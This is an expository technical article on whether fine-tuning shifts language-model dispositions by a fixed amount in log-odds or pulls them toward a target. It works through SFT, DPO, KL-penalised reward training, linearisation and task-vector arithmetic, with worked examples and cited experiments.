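# Does fine-tuning shift a language model's dispositions by a fixed amount or pull them toward a target?

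## The two pictures and how to tell them apart

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing language model behaves. Two simple pictures describe its effect on a model's tendencies. Under displacement, training adds the same shift to every model. Under attraction, training moves each model part of the way toward a common end point, so differences between models shrink. The predictions differ most for a model that starts out worse than its peers, which stays worse by the same margin under displacement, while the gap shrinks under attraction.

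### Training, weights and dispositions

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. It does this using its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts a huge collection of books, web pages and code well. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare the resulting base model to an author, who must understand the psychology of many characters to write them.

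Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. Preference training teaches it to favour the better of two responses, and direct preference optimization (DPO), a common version, does this relative to a fixed reference model. Either method can alter every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) requires fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W as a small correction.

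As a model processes text, it also produces activations, long lists of numbers that carry its intermediate results from layer to layer. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain that certain directions in this space correspond to features, and the further an activation lies along a direction, the more salient the feature. Researchers can use this without training the model by adding a steering vector, a fixed push along one direction, to the activations while the model runs.

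A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way, usually measured as a rate. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used 30 questions about self-interest, which test whether a model declines resources or influence that its task does not require. Each question came in six paraphrases, and a separate language model sorted the answers into categories. The rate is the share of answers in a category. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, it gave the aligned answer 12 percentage points less often after fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical advice than after fine-tuning on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the difference was 43 points, although the weights were the same. Comparing dispositions therefore requires keeping the settings fixed as well as the questions.

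### The two equations

Percentages are awkward to add to. Training that takes 30 points off a rate of 80% cannot take 30 points off a rate of 20%. Log-odds remove this obstacle. For a rate p, the log-odds are

x = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is 0 at 50%, about 1.39 at 80%, −1.39 at 20% and −4.6 at 1%, and has no upper or lower limit. Let x be the starting model's disposition on this scale and x' its disposition after fine-tuning. Displacement is then

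x' = x + d,

with the same d for every starting model. Attraction is

x' = (1 − k)x + kT,

where T is the target disposition and k, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the distance to T that training closes. A model already at T stays there.

Both equations are straight lines of the form x' = a + bx. Displacement has a = d and b = 1; attraction has a = kT and b = 1 − k. If two models receive identical training, subtracting one line from the other removes a and leaves

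x'₁ − x'₂ = b(x₁ − x₂).

The retention slope b is therefore the share of the initial difference that remains after training. It equals 1 under displacement and 0 when attraction is complete.

Suppose one model shows some bad trait on 20% of prompts and another shows it on 80%. The table compares a shift of d = −2 with attraction of strength k = 0.75 toward T = −3, where T corresponds to a rate of about 5%. Log-odds are in brackets.

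| | Before | After displacement | After attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% (−1.39) | 3% (−3.39) | 7% (−2.60) |
| Model B | 80% (1.39) | 35% (−0.61) | 13% (−1.90) |
| Gap in log-odds | 2.77 | 2.77 | 0.69 |

The average change is similar in both cases, −2 and −2.25, so a developer who tracked only the average would hardly notice the difference. But for Model B, it matters a great deal whether the trait remains on a third of prompts or an eighth. Model A does better under displacement here, because attraction has little effect on a model that is already near the target.

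Real training need not follow either picture. A slope above 1 would widen the initial differences, and a slope below 0 would reverse the order of the models. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, found widening in a related quantity. They changed one attribute of a persona in the prompt, such as its tolerance of risk, and measured how far the log-odds of the answer moved. Across seven pairs of open models, the average movement after training was 0.76 to 4.96 times its original size. This compares prompts within one model, whereas the retention slope compares different models, but the arithmetic is the same. In the open model OLMo-3, SFT amplified the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three tasks, so a slope estimated for one disposition may not hold for another.

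### What one comparison leaves open

Suppose a developer measures only Model A and sees its rate fall from 20% to 7%. Displacement with d = −1.21 fits this result perfectly, but so do attraction with k = 0.75 and T = −3 and complete attraction to a target of 7%. One measured change cannot determine two unknowns, a and b, however precise the measurement. The developer can tell the three candidates apart only by giving the same training to Model B, for which they predict final rates of 54%, 13% and 7%, respectively.

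A control run accounts for the changes fine-tuning can cause in a disposition even when the training data have no bearing on it. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), models' probabilities of preferring particular animals rose and fell irregularly during training on data generated without any such preference. For a similar reason, Kaplan used the model trained on correct medical advice as the reference point instead of the unmodified model. That comparison isolates the effect of the harmful content, but it leaves b unknown because the treated model and its control share a starting point.

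Even two starting models may be too few to tell the pictures apart if they start close together or the training is brief. The attraction equation rearranges to x' − x = k(T − x), so the shifts that two models receive differ by only k times the initial gap between them. With k = 0.1 and a remote target of T = −10, attraction takes starting rates of 20% and 25% to 9.6% and 12.0%. A constant shift that also took the first model to 9.6% would take the second to 12.3%, a difference of only 0.3 points from attraction. Kaplan's 30 questions could reliably detect changes of about 3 points at best, and halving that figure would take four times as many questions. In the limit where k shrinks to zero and T moves farther away so that kT stays constant, attraction becomes identical to displacement. Evidence for displacement therefore always depends on the range of starting models and the amount of training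 in the experiment.

Four kinds of experiment can distinguish the two pictures. The most direct is to give identical training to starting models with different dispositions, plot their final log-odds against their initial ones, and measure the slope. A model that scored high partly by luck will tend to score lower next time even if training did nothing, so noise in the starting rates flattens the slope and makes it look as if training pulled the models toward a target. Sampling every model's answers twice, as Kaplan did, shows how large the noise is.

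Repeating the same training on a single model is another option. Displacement adds d in every round, while attraction closes a fixed fraction of a shrinking distance, so that after n rounds

xₙ = T + (1 − k)ⁿ(x₀ − T).

Model A is at 7% after one round. Two more rounds would lower it to 2.2% and then 0.7% under displacement, or to 5.2% and then 4.9% under attraction.

A researcher can also push the model by some amount s during training, with a steering vector or a special prompt, and remove the push afterwards. Under displacement, the push doesn't change the final result, since (x + s) + d − s = x + d. Under attraction, training counteracts part of the push, so removing it leaves the model ks below where ordinary training would have left it. For Model A, with s = 1 and k = 0.75, the final rate is 3.4%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training. This prediction assumes that the push is equally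 strong before and after training.

The remaining test is to follow the fine-tuning with a different kind of training. Under displacement, the shifts add up to the same total in any order, and an early shift survives in full. Under attraction, each later stage keeps only a fraction 1 − k of the difference that earlier stages made, so the most recent target tends to dominate.

### The choice of scale

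These tests all compare amounts of change, which depend on the scale used. In the displacement example, the gap between Models A and B is constant in log-odds but falls from 60 to 32 percentage points. Someone looking only at percentages would conclude that the models had converged. The gap shrinks because percentages compress changes near 0 and 100. A small change δ in log-odds changes a rate p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ at 50% but only 0.01δ at 1%. Kaplan gives the hypothetical case of a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. That is a shift of 0.82 in log-odds, which would take a rate of 50% to 69%. Compression may also explain why preferences with higher initial probabilities fluctuated more during neutral training in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. Among low rates, fluctuations of equal size in log-odds are larger in percentage points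 when the starting rate is higher.

Psychologists have dealt with this problem for decades. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulate a mentoring programme that cuts resignations from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff. The programme helps on-site staff more in percentage points, but remote staff more in log-odds (1.46 against 0.59). Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give a general rule that they credit to the psychologist Geoff Loftus. If the two lines in such a plot do not cross, whichever variable is on the horizontal axis, some order-preserving change of scale makes them parallel. This applies to the attraction example, which would become displacement on a scale where the step from 7% to 13% counted as much as the step from 20% to 80%. In econometrics, *When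 Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) shows that two groups' trends are parallel on every such scale only if a stronger condition holds for the whole distribution of outcomes.

Some results can distinguish the two pictures on any scale that keeps the rates in the same order. If the same training raises the rate in one model and lowers it in another, a constant shift cannot explain the result, but a target between the two starting rates can. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) reports results close to this pattern. After fine-tuning on sets of 100 passages about animal welfare, most versions of Llama-3.2-1B were less favourable to animal welfare than before, while most versions of Mistral-7B, which started lower, were at or slightly above their starting level. The two models also differ in size and family, so the starting level may not be the reason. A constant shift would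 also be ruled out on every such scale if two models started at different rates and finished at the same one, unless both had reached a floor where the test cannot tell them apart.

For other results, the case for log-odds rests on evidence that separate influences add up on that scale. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements typical of five personas, including psychopathy. They varied the strength of a steering vector and the number of persona examples in the prompt. A formula that adds the two influences in log-odds predicted the model's answers in held-out settings with a correlation of 0.98. In percentages, the effect of increasing the steering strength follows an S-shaped curve.

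This additivity has limits. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) multiplied LoRA updates, other weight changes and steering vectors by larger and larger factors. The log-odds of the target behaviour grew roughly in proportion at first, then levelled off. Strong training could therefore look like a pull toward a target even in log-odds.

Averaging over prompts can also make equal shifts look unequal. Suppose one model has a rate of 50% on every prompt, and another has a rate of 1% on half the prompts and 99% on the rest. Both average 50%, but a shift of −2 in log-odds on every prompt lowers the first model's average to 12% and the second's only to 47%. This is a good reason to look at individual prompts as well as the average.

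### Direction and destination

Two models can change in the same direction without moving toward the same target. In the worked example, both models improved under displacement and under attraction, so their shared improvement doesn't distinguish the two. Agreement about direction is even easier to misread in the high-dimensional space of weights or activations. If two starting models are one unit apart and a target is ten units away, at a right angle to the line between them, the directions from the models to the target differ by less than six degrees. Attraction to a distant target would therefore produce nearly parallel changes, and only the end points can show whether the models have moved closer together.

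A language model gives each possible next token a score, or logit, before it computes probabilities. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) used these scores to apply a shared direction to different models. They measured how chat training had changed the scores in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, then added the same changes to the scores of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter base models. On a test that invites hateful text, toxic output fell to about zero, from 70% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 67% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Direct chat training has the same effect. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) extended the method across model families and improved Llama 3.1 with a shift from a small OLMo 2 model.

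The toxicity result fits displacement, but it hardly distinguishes the two pictures, because both base models started at almost the same rate and both ended at the floor. Arithmetic is more informative, although it is a capability and not a disposition. The largest base model solved 9.6% of word problems on its own, 32.0% with the borrowed shift and 51.8% after its own chat training. The borrowed shift improved accuracy, but by much less than direct training did.

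The answer can also depend on which quantity we measure. Marks and colleagues treat a training example as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is, and that character acts as a target. However, independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds, so training could shift the log-odds of a character by a fixed amount without doing the same to the model's behaviour. Suppose a good character shows the bad trait on 5% of prompts and a bad character on 60%, and two models start with probabilities of 20% and 80% on the good one. Their rates of the trait are 49% and 16%. Training that adds 4 to the log-odds of the good character in both models lowers the rates to 8.8% and 5.3%. Measured in log-odds, the retention slope is 1 for the probability of the character and about a third for the behaviour.

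## What each training objective pulls toward

A training objective is a formula that scores a model's outputs, and training adjusts the weights until no small change would improve the score. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning stops at a point that depends only on the training data, so it pulls every starting model toward the same target. DPO and reward training with a KL penalty, in their simplest form, stop at a fixed distance from a reference model. The reference is usually the starting model, so these methods shift it by a fixed amount. These results hold for the prompts in the training data. The effect on other prompts depends on how strongly the model's shared weights link one output to another.

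### Supervised fine-tuning

For a single prompt, let q(y) be the share of examples that give response y, and π(y) the probability that the model gives it. SFT minimises the loss

L = −Σ q(y) ln π(y).

The model computes π from its logits z, with π(y) proportional to exp(z(y)). Differentiating the loss gives

∂L/∂z(y) = π(y) − q(y).

Training therefore lowers the logit of any response that is more common in the model than in the data, and raises the logit of any response that is less common. The gradient vanishes when the two distributions match. (Later training on other data can still bring the earlier behaviour back.)

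Suppose we track only whether a response shows some trait, which happens at rate p in the model's responses and rate q in the training data. Each small step changes the model's log-odds x by −η(p − q), where η is the step size. The target is T = ln(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds at which p = q. If 5% of the examples show the trait, Model A from the previous section, which starts at 20%, moves down by 0.15η in the first step, and Model B, which starts at 80%, by 0.75η. The model with the higher rate always moves down more, or up less, so the gap between two models shrinks with every small step.

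This only approximates the attraction equation. Close to the target, the step is proportional to the remaining distance, as in the equation. Far from the target, the step levels off because p cannot exceed 1. Models at 80% and 99% are 4.3 and 7.5 units from the target in log-odds, but their first steps are 0.75η and 0.94η. Two models that both start far from the target can therefore look for a while as if training is shifting them by a fixed amount.

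The effect is strongest when every example shows the trait. Then q = 1, so the target log-odds are infinite and each step adds η(1 − p) to the model's log-odds. The table shows how two models change under this rule when the steps are very small.

| Sum of step sizes | Model starting at 1% | Model starting at 5% | Share of initial log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% | 100% |
| 2 | 7% | 23% | 88% |
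| 10 | 80% | 84% | 18% |

Fine-tuning with the same data and objective would look like a fixed shift to a researcher who stopped early and like a pull toward a target to one who trained for longer.

### Reward training with a KL penalty

In reward training, the model generates responses, a reward function r(y) scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model. With β as the strength of the penalty, training maximises

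J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the optimum with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which keeps the probabilities summing to 1. At the optimum, every response y satisfies

r(y) − β(ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y) + 1) + λ = 0.

Writing this out for two responses and subtracting one equation from the other removes λ and leaves

ln(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = ln(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

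The log-odds between the two responses equal the reference log-odds plus a constant, d = (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β. If each starting model is its own reference, this is displacement by d. When the bad response scores 1 point less than the good one and β is 0.5, d is −2, the shift used in the earlier example.

The same optimum can be written as π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), which is the reference distribution tilted toward high-reward outputs. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this form to statistical physics and control-theory work from 2005 and 2007, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

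*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewrites the objective as a distance between the model and this tilted distribution. Reward training therefore has a target, but the target depends on the reference model. If two models each serve as their own reference, their targets are as far apart as the models were before training. If a developer instead trains both against one shared reference, they have the same target, and training to the optimum removes the difference between them. So whether the outcome counts as displacement depends on the choice of reference, which is separate from the reward.

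The result also depends on β, which sets the strength of the penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as the penalty weakens, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring responses the reference model can give. Without a penalty, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), all the probability goes to the single best response. Every starting model would then end in the same place, so the penalty preserves their initial differences.

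Dispositions are more complicated because each one covers many different responses. Suppose good answers earn a reward of 1 and β is 0.5. All of Model A's bad answers are blatant and earn 0, which gives the shift of −2 as before. Half of Model B's bad answers have subtle flaws that the reward function doesn't detect, so they earn 1. Model B's log-odds of a bad answer then shift by only −0.57, and its rate of bad answers falls from 80% to 69%, where a shift of −2 would have lowered it to 35%. The formula shifts individual responses by constant amounts, but a disposition shifts equally in different models only if their good answers earn similar rewards and their bad answers do too.

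Real training may also stop well before the optimum. With two responses, the gradient of J with respect to the log-odds x is

p(1 − p)[r(y₁) − r(y₂) − β(x − x_ref)].

The factor p(1 − p) is small for rare responses, because a model that rarely gives a response rarely receives a reward or a penalty for it. A short training run therefore shifts rare behaviours much less than common ones.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) analyses a procedure that replaces the reference with the newly trained model after each round. At the optimum, each round adds r(y)/β to the exponent of the tilt. After n rounds the tilt is exp(n·r(y)/β), the same as after one round with a penalty n times weaker. In experiments, the two procedures reached similar scores from the reward model, but resetting the reference gave significantly better results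 on the true reward, which the equation for the optimum cannot explain.

### Direct preference optimization

DPO reaches the same optimum without a separate reward function. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another is

P = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where σ converts log-odds into a probability. At the optimum of J, the reward difference equals β times the shift in log-odds. Substituting this, as *FestDPO* (2026) does, gives P = σ(βm), where m is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the reference. Solving for m gives

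m = ln(P/(1 − P))/β.

The shift depends on the preferences and on β but not on the starting rate. With β = 0.1, a common setting, it can be large even when annotators are almost evenly divided. If 60% of annotators prefer a response, the shift m is about 4.05, enough to raise the model's rate of choosing that response over the alternative from 1% to 37%.

When the preference is unanimous, P is 1 and m is infinite. Many datasets come close to this because they contain only one verdict on each pair of responses. Training then has no stopping point, so the size of the shift depends on how long and how fast the developer trains. For one pair, the loss is −ln σ(βm), and its gradient with respect to the log-odds, −βσ(−βm), shrinks as m grows but never reaches zero.

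The gradient depends on the starting model only through m, which is zero at the start if the model is its own reference. In this simple setting, every model receives the same shift at every moment of training, not just at the optimum. If the models share a reference instead, they start at different values of m, the one further behind moves faster, and the gap between them shrinks. Reward training doesn't give every model the same shift throughout, because rare responses move slowly.

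The DPO loss constrains only the difference in likelihood between the preferred and rejected responses. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO gradient into a part that raises the preferred response and a part that lowers the rejected one. The loss can improve even when both become less likely, if the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to responses outside the pair, which may or may not show the trait in question.

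### Prompts outside the training data

So far, each prompt has had its own adjustable log-odds. In a real model, every prompt uses the same weights, so training on one changes the output on others. The usual way to analyse this is to assume that outputs change in proportion to small changes in the weights. For a prompt u,

f(u) ≈ f₀(u) + g(u)·(θ − θ₀),

where f₀(u) is the starting output, g(u) is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights, and θ − θ₀ is the change in the weights, also called the task vector. The neural tangent kernel, K(u, v) = g(u)·g(v), measures how much a training step on prompt v also moves the output on prompt u.

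Under squared loss, this approximation has an exact solution. Let U be the training prompts, Y their target outputs and K the matrix of kernel values between them. After gradient descent for a time t, in suitable units, the outputs on the training prompts are

f(U) = Y + e^(−Kt)(f₀(U) − Y),

and the output on any other prompt u is

f(u) = f₀(u) + K(u, U)K⁻¹(I − e^(−Kt))(Y − f₀(U)).

On the training prompts, the initial error decays to zero, so the starting outputs no longer matter. On any other prompt, the model keeps its starting output in full and gains a correction, which depends on how wrong it was on the training prompts and on the kernel. With one training prompt v and a target y, the end result is

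f(u) = f₀(u) + ρ(y − f₀(v)), with ρ = K(u, v)/K(v, v).

Models A and B have log-odds of −1.39 and 1.39 for a bad answer to some question. Suppose both have log-odds of 1 on a training prompt about something else, where the target is −3, and ρ is 0.5. Training takes both to −3 on the training prompt, which is complete attraction. On the original question, it changes each model's log-odds by 0.5 × (−3 − 1) = −2. The gap between them stays the same, so this is exact displacement.

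This works because the models agreed on the training prompt. If each model's initial log-odds had been the same on the training prompt as on the original question, the corrections would be −0.8 for Model A and −2.2 for Model B, and half the gap would remain. In general, when two models differ by the same amount on both prompts, the retention slope on a prompt outside the training data is 1 − ρ. The slope is close to 1 for a prompt barely related to the training data and close to 0 for a near-copy of a training prompt.

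Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that fitting a model to a few new examples under squared loss often unavoidably changes its outputs on other inputs. The average squared change on those inputs has a lower limit, which rises with the size of the edit and the overlap between the gradients. Keeping the weight changes small does not remove this limit. In their experiments with linear and small non-linear models, the spillover tracked gradient overlap rather than input similarity. The theorem concerns the size of the change in one model, so it does not establish whether two starting models would change equally.

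### Where the linear solution fails

The linear approximation is good only while the weights stay close to where they began. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites recent evidence that fine-tuning of language models is nearly linear, but adds that linearised networks lack much of real networks' ability to learn new features. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning is not always linear. They make it more linear by adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² for moving the weights, and they prove a limit on how far the real model can then differ from its linear approximation. Too strong a penalty worsens performance on the task.

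That penalty also weakens the pull toward the targets. With their loss, the linear solution keeps a share λ/(λ + 2κ) of the initial error, where κ is the strength of the kernel for that pattern of errors. If κ equals λ, a third of the initial difference between two models remains even on the training data, however long training continues.

A more serious problem for comparing models is that the solution gives two models the same correction only if they have the same kernel. Lightly fine-tuned copies of one base model may have nearly the same kernel. But models with different pretraining have different gradients, so the same data could shift one far more than another on a prompt outside the training set, even if the linear approximation is excellent for both.

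Language models also usually train with the SFT loss rather than squared loss. Each small step then depends on p − q, not on the distance to a target in log-odds, and if every example shows the same trait, training has no finite end point. For a single small step, the correction on other prompts still has the same form. K must also be invertible, which rules out contradictory examples. Awasthi and colleagues also assume few examples, gradients that change smoothly and a small initial error, and their lower limit weakens as the dataset grows.

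### How stances change at each stage

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions through SFT and preference training. They asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, sampled five answers per question, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, or on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions. Of the WildChat examples related to their questions, 62.8% were neutral, while 61.9% of the related Alpaca examples were supportive.

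SFT quickly moved the models toward the prevailing stance in the data. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points during training on WildChat and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. That speed is consistent with attraction toward a target, in which most of the movement comes early. The results on abortion are more informative. The table gives the change in the share of neutral answers, in percentage points.

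| Base model | After WildChat | After Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | +76 | +13 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | +73 | +10 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | +58 | +4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | +40 | −15 |

Training on Alpaca made three models more neutral and one less neutral, which fits a pull toward a target between their starting rates but not a constant shift. If the larger Qwen model was initially the most neutral, such a pull would also explain why WildChat raised its neutrality least. This evidence is only suggestive because the models differ in more than their starting rates. Both columns also subtract the same measurement of the base model, so an error in that measurement would produce some of this pattern by itself.

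Preference training on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets usually took nearly the same stance. In the KL-penalty formula, the reward difference between stances is then close to zero, and so is d. Training on UltraFeedback still raised support for climate action by 20 points with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method of reward training, and by 27 points with SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model.

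To strengthen the signal, the researchers generated a supporting and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts and labelled one side as preferred throughout. DPO then had large effects. In the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat, support for abortion rose by 84 points when supporting responses were preferred, and opposition rose by 90 points when the labels were reversed. On immigration, the increases were 53 and 46 points. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances the model already takes and only partly teaches it ones it rarely takes. A constant shift in log-odds would produce the same contrast. For example, adding 3 to the log-odds raises a rate of 27% to 88%, but a rate of 2% only to 29%.

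PPO barely moved this model on the same data, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty. But they ran PPO at one-twentieth of the learning rate they used for DPO, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective. PPO had a larger effect after SFT on Alpaca, where it raised opposition to immigration by 37 points when the preferred responses opposed it. The paper gives identical changes for the Llama and Qwen versions of this experiment, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error. Bhatia and colleagues also report that DPO moved stances less when β was smaller, whereas at the optimum a smaller β allows a larger shift. This suggests that their runs ended far from the optimum.

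### Models trained on their own outputs

Training a model on its own outputs is a useful test because SFT and DPO should have very different effects. SFT on a large sample of the model's own answers should leave it unchanged, because the data distribution q equals the model's distribution π and the expected gradient is zero. If the model is instead trained by DPO to prefer its own answers to those of an earlier model, each round should add another shift.

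Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* with seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, hopelessness and a superstitious optimism they call "lucky". They trained an initial model on a few examples of a trait to produce a seed model. In each later cycle, they sampled responses from the latest model and trained on them. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait from 1 to 100 on 12 prompts, and they counted a run as amplification if the score rose at least 15 points above the seed model's in the fourth cycle or later.

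With SFT, the traits mostly persisted or faded. When models wrote free-form documents instead of answering questions, only 12 of 270 trials amplified the trait. Amplification was fragile in the question-and-answer setting too. In one case, using 26 seed examples instead of 24 made the trait decay instead. When the researchers retrained the seed model with a new random seed in configurations that had shown amplification, the effect returned in 1 of 170 attempts. Where the trait did grow, the text often became incoherent, and the most "lucky" SFT model produced little but emojis.

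In these experiments, each cycle trained a fresh copy of the initial model on the previous cycle's outputs. If training closes a fraction k of the distance between the initial model and the model that wrote the data, then kⁿ of the seeded trait remains after n cycles. With k = 0.9, about half remains after six cycles, and with k = 0.99, about four-fifths remains after twenty. This fits the finding that traits lasted better when each cycle used more data. With enough examples, a tendency toward mystical and effusive language persisted for 20 cycles without growing.

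DPO gave a different result when each cycle continued from the previous model. The latest model supplied the preferred responses and served as the reference, while the initial model supplied the rejected responses. The "lucky" and mystical traits grew over successive cycles, in some runs nearly to the maximum score. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment grew very little. Most of these models stayed coherent, although their sentences became shorter. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the amplification mostly disappeared. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and its score stopped rising after the second cycle.

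Displacement predicts this result. If each cycle adds a shift d to the previous model, n cycles add nd. If each cycle instead restarts from the initial model, the total never exceeds a single shift. The size of d can vary because the preferred responses change from cycle to cycle. The preferences are one-sided because the latest model's answers are always preferred, so the amount of training determines the size of each step.

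The contrast with SFT is weaker evidence than it appears, because the SFT cycles also restarted from the initial model. Restarting prevents shifts from accumulating, whether fine-tuning moves dispositions by a fixed amount or pulls them toward a target. Two smaller experiments partly address this. Roe and colleagues trained one model continually on its own documents, without restarting, and found no amplification. They also ran SFT from the previous model for one trait, hopelessness, using configurations that had already shown amplification. With the original seed model, the trait grew again in 16 of 30 repetitions, compared with 20 of 30 when each cycle restarted. With a retrained seed model, it grew in none of the 30 in either case. Continuing from the previous model did not make SFT behave like DPO, at least for the one model and the one trait tested.

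The DPO comparison also has a gap, because restarting changes both the model that training begins from and the reference model, which have different roles in the theory. Continuing from the latest model while keeping the initial model as the reference would separate their effects. If the reference is what matters, the trait should then grow much more slowly from cycle to cycle, even though the weights carry over.

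## Adding, scaling and subtracting weight changes

A researcher can save the weight change from one fine-tuning run and then double it, subtract it or add it to another model. These operations often have roughly the effects expected from the arithmetic, provided the changes are moderate in size and the models share a pretrained ancestor. The results show only what a finished weight change does. Training from a different starting model might have produced a different change, so fine-tuning may not be a fixed shift even though these results make it look like one.

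### Task vectors

By 2022, researchers knew that moving a pretrained model's weights gradually toward those of its fine-tuned version steadily raised accuracy on the new task. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, treated the difference between the two sets of weights as an object in its own right. They called it the task vector,

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre,

where θ_pre and θ_ft are the weights before and after fine-tuning. To edit a model with weights θ, they set

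θ_new = θ + λτ,

and used held-out data to choose the scale λ.

Researchers used subtraction to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They first fine-tuned it on highly toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Then they subtracted the resulting change in weights, called the task vector, from the original model. Toxic outputs fell to 0.8%, and the model still predicted Wikipedia text almost as well as before. A random vector of the same size left toxicity at 4.8%, so the reduction was not just an effect of disturbing the model. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments lowered toxicity only to 1.8%.

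The toxic training raised the model's log-odds by 3.27, and the subtraction lowered them by 1.83. If training shifted the log-odds by a fixed amount, these shifts would be equal and opposite at λ = −1. But the researchers tuned the scale, so the smaller downward shift does not by itself mean that subtraction is weaker than addition.

Ilharco and colleagues tested addition on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned it separately on eight classification tasks, including traffic signs and satellite images. A model with two task vectors added kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models. With all eight added, it kept 91.2%. The vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, which the researchers suggested might limit interference.

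The third operation, analogy, combines both. To recognise sketches of lions without training on any, one can compute

τ_sketch lion = τ_sketch dog + (τ_real lion − τ_real dog).

The experiment split 125 kinds of object into two sets and used photographs and sketches of each, making four groups. Vectors from three of the groups raised accuracy on the fourth by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the pretrained model. Collecting and labelling about a hundred examples from the fourth group would have given a similar gain.

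All the models in these experiments descended from a shared pretrained model, but the researchers sometimes added a vector to a different starting point from the one that produced it. In one test, they tried adding task vectors from 427 public models to T5 language models that they had already fine-tuned. The best choices raised the average score on four language tasks from 78.1 to 78.6, a small gain for a search over so many candidates.

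### Why the vectors combine

The linear approximation in the previous section could explain why task arithmetic works, because if outputs change in proportion to changes in the weights, the effects of two task vectors must add up. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) tested this on CLIP models by applying ordinary task vectors to a linear approximation of each network. In the smallest model, adding eight vectors gave an average accuracy of 71.4% in the real network but only 57.1% in the approximation. Task arithmetic therefore depends partly on non-linear effects.

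They proposed a weaker condition, weight disentanglement, in which each task vector changes the outputs only for its own task's inputs. For two vectors with scales α₁ and α₂, this means that

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁)

for every input x in task 1, and likewise for task 2. Outputs on all other inputs stay the same. The response to α₁ can be any shape, as long as α₂ does not affect it.

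Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how well real models meet this condition by counting how often adding the second vector changed a prediction on the first task, and vice versa. Such changes were rare close to the pretrained weights and became more common at scales above 1. Pretraining was essential. When they fine-tuned networks from random weights, the smallest network reached 48.5% accuracy on single tasks, but adding its task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as an untrained network.

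Tangent-space training strengthens disentanglement by fine-tuning the network's linear approximation and using it in place of the original network. Adding the resulting weight changes gave accuracy up to 5.8 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Subtracting them also removed more of the unwanted task, leaving accuracy on it up to 13.1 points lower.

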